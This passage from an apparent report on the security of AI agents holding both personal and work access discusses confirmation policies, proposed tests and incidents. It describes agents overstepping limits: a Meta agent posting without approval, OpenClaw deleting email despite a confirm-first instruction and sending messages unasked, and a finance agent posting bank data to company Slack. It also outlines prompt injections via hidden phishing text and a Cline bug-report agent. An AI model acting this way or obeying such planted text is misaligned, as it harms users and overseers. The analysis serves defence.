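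### Asking about everything or only about serious actions

Asking before every step gives the user the most chances to stop an attack. But if Dana's agent takes 200 steps a day and she spends five seconds on each request, she will lose about 17 minutes a day and probably stop reading them. If the agent asks only before the day's six high-privilege actions, she can spend half a minute on each and lose three minutes. Anthropic's sandbox and the data labels of Kim and colleagues both reduce the number of requests by handling the safer steps without the user.

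Asking the user to confirm fewer actions helps only if the agent still asks about the risky ones. EchoLeak disclosed data when an app displayed an answer, so an agent that asked only before sending mail would not have prevented the leak. Saving a note to memory also looks harmless, but a false note can redirect a payment a week later.

OpenAI tested a version of selective approval in simulated workplaces with messaging, email, sales and other applications. The tasks were deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Under a "confirmation policy", the model was supposed to stop and ask the user before certain actions, such as making a purchase or sending some kinds of messages.

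| Share of cases with a harmful result | GPT-5.6 Sol, without and with the policy | GPT-6 Astra, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 18.8% and 8.0% | 3.4% and 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% and 7.4% | 6.8% and 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% and 8.8% | 4.3% and 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% and 8.4% | 1.7% and 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol, especially for payments. Astra caused far fewer problems without the policy, so it had less room to improve, and its rate of data leaks did not fall. The need for permission is obvious before a purchase, but the model may miss it when a disclosure happens through an ordinary message or shared file.

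In this test, the model decides when the policy applies, so the user's protection depends on the model. An agent that wrongly treats a stranger's text as an instruction may also wrongly conclude that it already has permission. A control outside the model can require confirmation for every payment above a set amount, regardless of the model's judgment.

For payments and changes to access rights, it is therefore better if requests for the user's approval are rare and come from outside the model. These actions are few, and the user can check them against a known payee or person. Approval protects less well against information leaks, because there are many more messages than payments and the private detail may be one clause in a long draft.

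### A test for agents with both kinds of access

Most of these results come from agents that work in one setting. AgentDojo includes both office and banking tasks, but each case takes its user task and its injection task from the same setting, so no case tests whether a work email can trigger a payment from a private bank account. ConVerse gives an assistant someone's personal records and tests it against an outside company, but doesn't involve an employer's systems.

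In OpenAI's tests of Dots, human testers, often posing as colleagues or outside services, tried to get Dots to reveal sensitive data or add outsiders to internal meetings. Some tried to make a Dot send data from an openai.com address to a gmail.com address, the sort of transfer an employer would worry about. All of these attempts failed.

OpenAI also tested for mistakes over a long series of tasks. A Dot completed one task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, all in the same environment. Its permissions often changed along the way without the user mentioning it, so the Dot had to work out the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI found no severe breaches, but it found moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten.

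OpenAI says a reasonable user may not strongly object to these moderate violations. Dana's employer might object more, since carrying information between unrelated tasks can put a private bank report in a company channel. The rise from 8.6% to 19.7% suggests that short tests understate the risk for an agent that runs for months.

A test that could settle the dispute would give one agent access to a simulated personal inbox and bank account, and to an employer's simulated mail, files and payment system. The agent would keep its memory for several simulated weeks. Attackers would know its defences, have a fixed number of attempts, and be able to start from the personal or the company accounts. Researchers would test the model alone, then add classifiers, then add real users who approve or refuse requests during a normal working day. The researchers would include a few harmful requests and count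 how many the users refused.

Researchers should also give the same tasks to two separate agents, with users moving information between them by hand. The comparison would show how much harm separation prevents and how much work it adds. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one simulated month in 1,000 ends in serious harm, researchers would need about 3,000 independent simulated months without any.

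If the single agent completed more tasks than the separate pair and did no more harm, Dana's employer would have good reason to allow it. If most of the harm came from actions that users had approved, the employer could keep the agent but would have to block those actions in software or have a second person approve them.

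## What has gone wrong in practice

Without results from such a test, people arguing about where the main danger lies rely largely on public incidents. Willison and Meta's Rule of Two concentrate on hostile text. Companies that sell identity tools tend to stress stolen tokens and keys, while others point to agents that do damage without an attacker. The main danger affects what Dana's employer should buy first, because a filter for malicious text won't stop a thief who already holds a token, and cancelling tokens faster won't keep an agent from picking the wrong Slack channel.

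A company that has investigated its own breach usually knows best what the intruder reached, but it has reasons to understate the damage. Attackers' claims are weaker evidence, because saying they stole more raises the data's price and puts more pressure on the victim to pay a ransom.

### The breach at Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems through an AI tool that an employee had connected to a work account.

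The tool was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai had released for consumers in June 2025. Its agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in the user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that Vercel was not a customer. But at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a Vercel account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee do this.

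In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. On 19 April, after receiving information from Vercel, it announced that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens from some consumer users. The shutdown would not by itself have cancelled those tokens, because Google decides whether to accept a token for a Google account. Users had no reason to withdraw the product's access to their accounts in March, because Context.ai had not yet realised that the tokens were at risk.

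According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into a Vercel environment. The attacker then listed and decrypted some customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs. Neither company's statement explains how a stolen token led to control of the employee's whole Google account.

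The attacker read variables that Vercel describes as "non-sensitive", meaning that customers had not marked them as sensitive, a setting that stops anyone from reading a variable's value later. But some of these variables may still have held API keys, database passwords or signing keys. Vercel told customers to treat them as potentially exposed and replace them. It also warned that deleting a Vercel project would not be enough, because a stolen key could still open other systems.

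Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a small number of additional accounts in a wider search of its logs. It has no evidence that the attacker read variables marked as sensitive, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*. Vercel also publishes software packages that many developers install, so tampering with those could have spread the attack much further. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies confirmed that the attacker had not compromised any of the packages. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

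How the attack began is less certain. The security company Trend Micro traces it to around February, when Context.ai was infected with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other login data. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai mentions this malware in its statement.

An employee gave a consumer product broad access to a work account, and a thief later used that access. Neither statement suggests that an agent misbehaved or that anyone misled a model, so Dana's employer could face the same problem even if Dana's agent never made a mistake. Vercel says the wider compromise of Context.ai's OAuth app may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

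### The Drift token thefts

A larger theft in 2025 followed a similar pattern. The sales-software company Salesloft owned Drift, a website chat agent that held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce systems. Between 8 and 18 August, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from many of those systems, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google's threat intelligence team counted more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to access a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

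People claiming responsibility for the thefts told the news site BleepingComputer that they had taken about 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. Google gave a similar number of companies, but the number of records is their own claim, and they had reason to exaggerate it because they were using the data for extortion.

Unlike the Context.ai product at Vercel, Drift was a business tool that companies had chosen, so a ban on personal agents would not have prevented the Drift thefts. In both cases, an outside vendor held many customers' tokens, which a thief could use without going through the agent.

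### A bank report in the wrong channel

The software executive in Heaton's case was Shane Mac, who used several Grok Bots. One was a personal "CFO" agent with read-only access to his bank accounts. He told it to prepare a monthly report and send it only to him, in "My Personal Exec Team", his group chat with his agents. On its first monthly run in October 2026, the agent posted the report to the "Exec-team" channel in his company's Slack. Heaton writes that Mac's head of product contacted Mac, thinking he had meant to post the company's bank balance.

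Mac's AI agent posted a report under his name that included his bank balances and an itemised account of his spending, down to septic tank drains for a home gym he was building in a barn. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank Balances* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the exchange that followed, in which the agent took the blame and said it would delete the report if it was still up.

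Mac had connected Slack to one of his other agents, but all his agents shared the same connections, so the finance agent could post to Slack even though its task did not require it. Every Bot on an account uses the same computer, including its files, browser cookies and signed-in sessions, according to the product documentation quoted in Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026). *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to this shared computer.

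The similar names probably contributed too. An agent that searches for "exec team" has to choose between two plausible results, and in this case the wrong one had many more readers. The agent could not have posted there without access to Slack, and it might have chosen correctly if the names had been less alike. Mac's posts and screenshots show what happened, but the agent's reason for choosing that channel is only inferred from the names.

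Read-only access protected Mac from an unwanted payment, but not from a disclosure. To prevent a disclosure, he could have given the agent a destination it could not change, or tested the report with invented figures first. He responded by disconnecting everything, including Google, his calendars, his bank and his payment services. Deleting only the finance agent might not have been enough. Cursor's product documentation page *Work with Grok Bot* warns that files and sign-ins can remain on the shared computer after a user deletes a Bot.

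Heaton points out that the same mistake could put work information in a personal channel. That would be harder to catch. Mac's colleague noticed the bank report because it appeared in a company channel, but an employer cannot see a customer list that an agent posts in a private family chat.

Sharing an agent with colleagues adds another risk. Since 28 September, Grok Bot users have been able to publish a personal Bot as a "Team Bot". When a colleague talks to it in the app, it follows the owner's instructions but runs on the colleague's own cloud computer, with the colleague's sign-ins. In a Slack channel, it uses a separate shared computer instead, according to Digital Matters. A badly written instruction from the owner could therefore affect a colleague's private accounts, and the Teams plan has no audit logs to help an administrator find out what happened.

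### Other mistakes by agents and users

In March 2026, an in-house agent at Meta gave wrong advice that led to a security incident. An engineer had used it to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. According to The Verge, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, and an employee acted on it. Landymore's *Panic Stations* relays reports by The Information and The Verge that sensitive data then became visible to people who were not authorised to see it. Meta said that no one had mishandled user data.

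The agent's only known unauthorised action was to post a reply, although Landymore calls the agent "rogue". A person then made the change that exposed the data. A colleague's bad advice could have had the same result, so Meta would also need a check on changes to access rights, whoever suggests them.

An agent can also lose an instruction that its user gave correctly. In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She attributed this to the agent dropping her instruction when it shortened its working text, which had grown too long. A gatekeeper that required approval for deletions would have kept the rule outside that text.

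Some Muse chats that included company documents have been publicly accessible. An employee can paste or upload a document into a personal agent's chat even if the agent has no connection to the employer's systems. Such an exposure may result from the user's choice, a confusing setting or a fault in the vendor's software. Better sharing controls would help with the first two, but only the vendor can fix the third. In a related case in 2025, OpenAI removed a ChatGPT option that let search engines find shared conversations, because people could publish private material by accident.

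Sources at several banks have also described agents acting independently of users' instructions, but with little detail, according to Bonk (2026) in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*. A bank can see what happens in an account, but normally not the conversation between the customer and the agent. It would need the agent's records, or the customer's description of the instructions, to tell an agent's mistake from a request that the customer has forgotten or regrets.

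### How criminals use hostile text

Criminals have begun to send phishing emails containing instructions that a person cannot see but an AI assistant can read. Heaton describes findings about these emails by the security companies Barracuda and Malwarebytes. One email tried to make an assistant's summary include a false priority task telling the reader to change a supplier's bank details.

This is evidence of attempts, with no confirmed loss. It suggests that some criminals think enough of their targets use assistants that the extra text is worth adding. The attack doesn't need an agent with access to payments, because an employee who trusts the summary could change the bank details. Heaton recommends checking the original message before acting on anything an assistant suggests about payments. That would work well here, because the employee would find no visible request to change the bank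 details. It would not help with a fraudulent email that makes the request openly, so the employee should also phone the supplier on a known number.

Much of the other evidence about hostile text comes from researchers, who demonstrate flaws and report them to vendors. One such flaw, EchoLeak, had no known victims.

A case from February 2026 did cause confirmed harm. Cline, which makes a programming assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports that anyone could submit on GitHub. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could write a report that misled the agent and exposed the credentials Cline used to publish its software. According to Khan, someone else found his test and used the weakness against Cline. On 17 February, an intruder used a publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers.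 Cline withdrew it after about eight hours.

OpenClaw is not malware, so the direct damage seems to have been small, but an intruder with the same access could have distributed something worse. Cline had tried to revoke its credentials after Khan published his findings, but one token remained valid. Hostile text exposed a credential, and the stolen access then allowed the release. A count that assigns one cause to each incident would leave out one of these two.

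### What OpenClaw users and developers report

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for incidents less prominent than the dramatic ones that make headlines in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email, ...*, published in October. They collected more than 25,000 posts written between January and July 2026 on 13 Reddit forums, and 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub project.

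Two language models screened the Reddit posts and agreed on 1,218 candidates. People checked these and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. They also kept 180 of the GitHub issues, 137 of which developers had already closed. The researchers matched each report to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and found 521 instances of 59 types.

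| Group | Instances | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Weak login checks or overly broad permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Private chats or keys visible in outputs or logs |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text or other input that the software handles unsafely |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Skills or plugins that run untrusted code |
| Secrets, network, resources and monitoring | 93 | 17.9% | Passwords in plain text, open network services, runaway tasks or missing logs |

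Access problems were about twice as common as injection problems in these reports, but the figures don't show which danger is greater. The access group includes careless settings as well as flaws an attacker could use, and the injection group includes ordinary programming errors as well as prompt injection. A report can also count several times. The 162 Reddit posts produced 329 instances, about two each, and the 180 GitHub issues produced 192, just over one each, so long Reddit posts that list many worries have more influence on the totals.

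Some reports describe incidents. One user wrote that OpenClaw had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another described an agent that got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text a model processes, in six hours. Other reports warn about what could happen, including the post that gave the study its title, which is about what a malicious email could make an agent do. Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could exploit the reported weaknesses, and they caution that their figures do not show how common each weakness is among OpenClaw users.

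The screening may also have missed relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 randomly chosen posts that both models had rejected and found no security concerns. By the 3/n rule, up to 1.5% of the rejected posts could still be relevant. Across roughly 24,000 rejected posts, that would be about 360, more than twice as many as the study kept. The actual number may be far lower, and the researchers treat their counts as minimum estimates.

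Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 suggestions from Reddit users for making OpenClaw safer. The most common were limits on access (27%), isolation (17%) and monitoring (14%), while 10% involved human approval. The suggestions indicate which protections users felt they had to add themselves, though a measure's popularity doesn't show that it works. The researchers argue that developers should build such controls into agents and turn them on by default.

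### Which safeguards would have helped

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the published facts. They assume each safeguard works as designed and is the only one in use. Separation also includes keeping consumer agents off work accounts, even agents with no access to the employee's private accounts.

| Case | Separation | Runtime containment | Information flow control | Delegation |
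|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel and Context.ai | Stopped: no grant on the work account | Missed: the thief could use the token elsewhere | Missed: the thief could bypass the agent's checks | Limited: a narrow, short-lived token opens less |
| Salesloft Drift | Missed: an approved company tool | Missed: same reason as Vercel | Missed: same reason as Vercel | Limited: same reason as Vercel |
| Grok Bot bank report | Stopped: no access to company Slack | Missed: the agent had access to both services | Stopped: colleagues could not read bank data | Stopped, if the task's grant excluded Slack |
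| Meta's internal agent | Missed: the incident stayed within the company | Limited: the post could wait for approval | Missed: a person acted on the advice | Limited: the agent could lack permission to post |
| Deleted inbox | Missed: the agent needed access to the inbox | Stopped, if deletions needed approval | Missed: no hostile text or disclosure | Stopped, if the grant was read-only |
| Public Muse chats | Limited: employees could still paste documents | Missed: publication happened outside the runtime | Limited, if the sharing feature checked labels | Missed: a person could supply the document |
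| Cline's bug-report agent | Missed: no personal accounts involved | Limited: the agent could run without access to publishing credentials | Stopped: outside text could not trigger risky commands | Limited: the agent could have separate credentials |
| Hidden text in phishing emails | Missed, if the email and task were both at work | Missed: summarising mail is a permitted action | Limited: the task could carry a low-trust label | Limited: a person could still change the details |

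The two token thefts show a limit of runtime containment and information flow control. Both safeguards check what an agent does, so they can't stop a thief who uses the agent's stolen token on another computer. They could still help the vendor protect its stored tokens, but an employer that connects to the vendor has to trust it to use them.

Several ratings depend on details that neither the companies nor the users have published. For example, delegation might have stopped the attack on Vercel if each token had been tied to a secret key kept away from the compromised server. Separation would have stopped Mac's disclosure only if none of his personal agents had been able to access his company Slack, because the agents shared their connections.

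### Why public cases cannot give a failure rate

Public cases can't show how often agents fail because they include only some of the failures and omit the tasks where a failure could have occurred but didn't. Ten incidents would be alarming among 1,000 tasks but much less so among a billion.

Some kinds of incident are also more likely than others to become public. Suppose 100 agents disclose data by mistake and another 100 do so because of hostile text. If people notice 60 of the mistakes but only ten of the attacks, and half of the noticed incidents in each group become public, there will be 30 reports of mistakes and five of attacks. Mistakes would then look six times as common as attacks, even though they were equally frequent.

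A disclosure such as Mac's is easy to notice because colleagues see it at once. An attacker who makes an agent send data out has reason to hide it, and an employer may not log the agent's actions separately from the employee's. Stolen tokens can also go unnoticed for weeks, but large breaches often lead to investigations and notices to customers. The number of public reports for each cause therefore depends partly on who discovers the problem and who has to disclose it.

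Researchers would also have to agree on what to count. They could count the Drift thefts as one incident at a vendor or as more than 700 at its customers. They could count the phishing emails as attacks as soon as criminals send them, or only after someone loses money. Products such as Muse and Dots are only a few months old, so even a careful count could soon be out of date.

Vendors could provide better figures on agents with access to both personal and company accounts by publishing the number of tasks in their records, the number that resulted in harm, and their definition of harm. Independent reviewers could then check a random sample of tasks, with users' permission and private details removed, to estimate how many failures went unreported.
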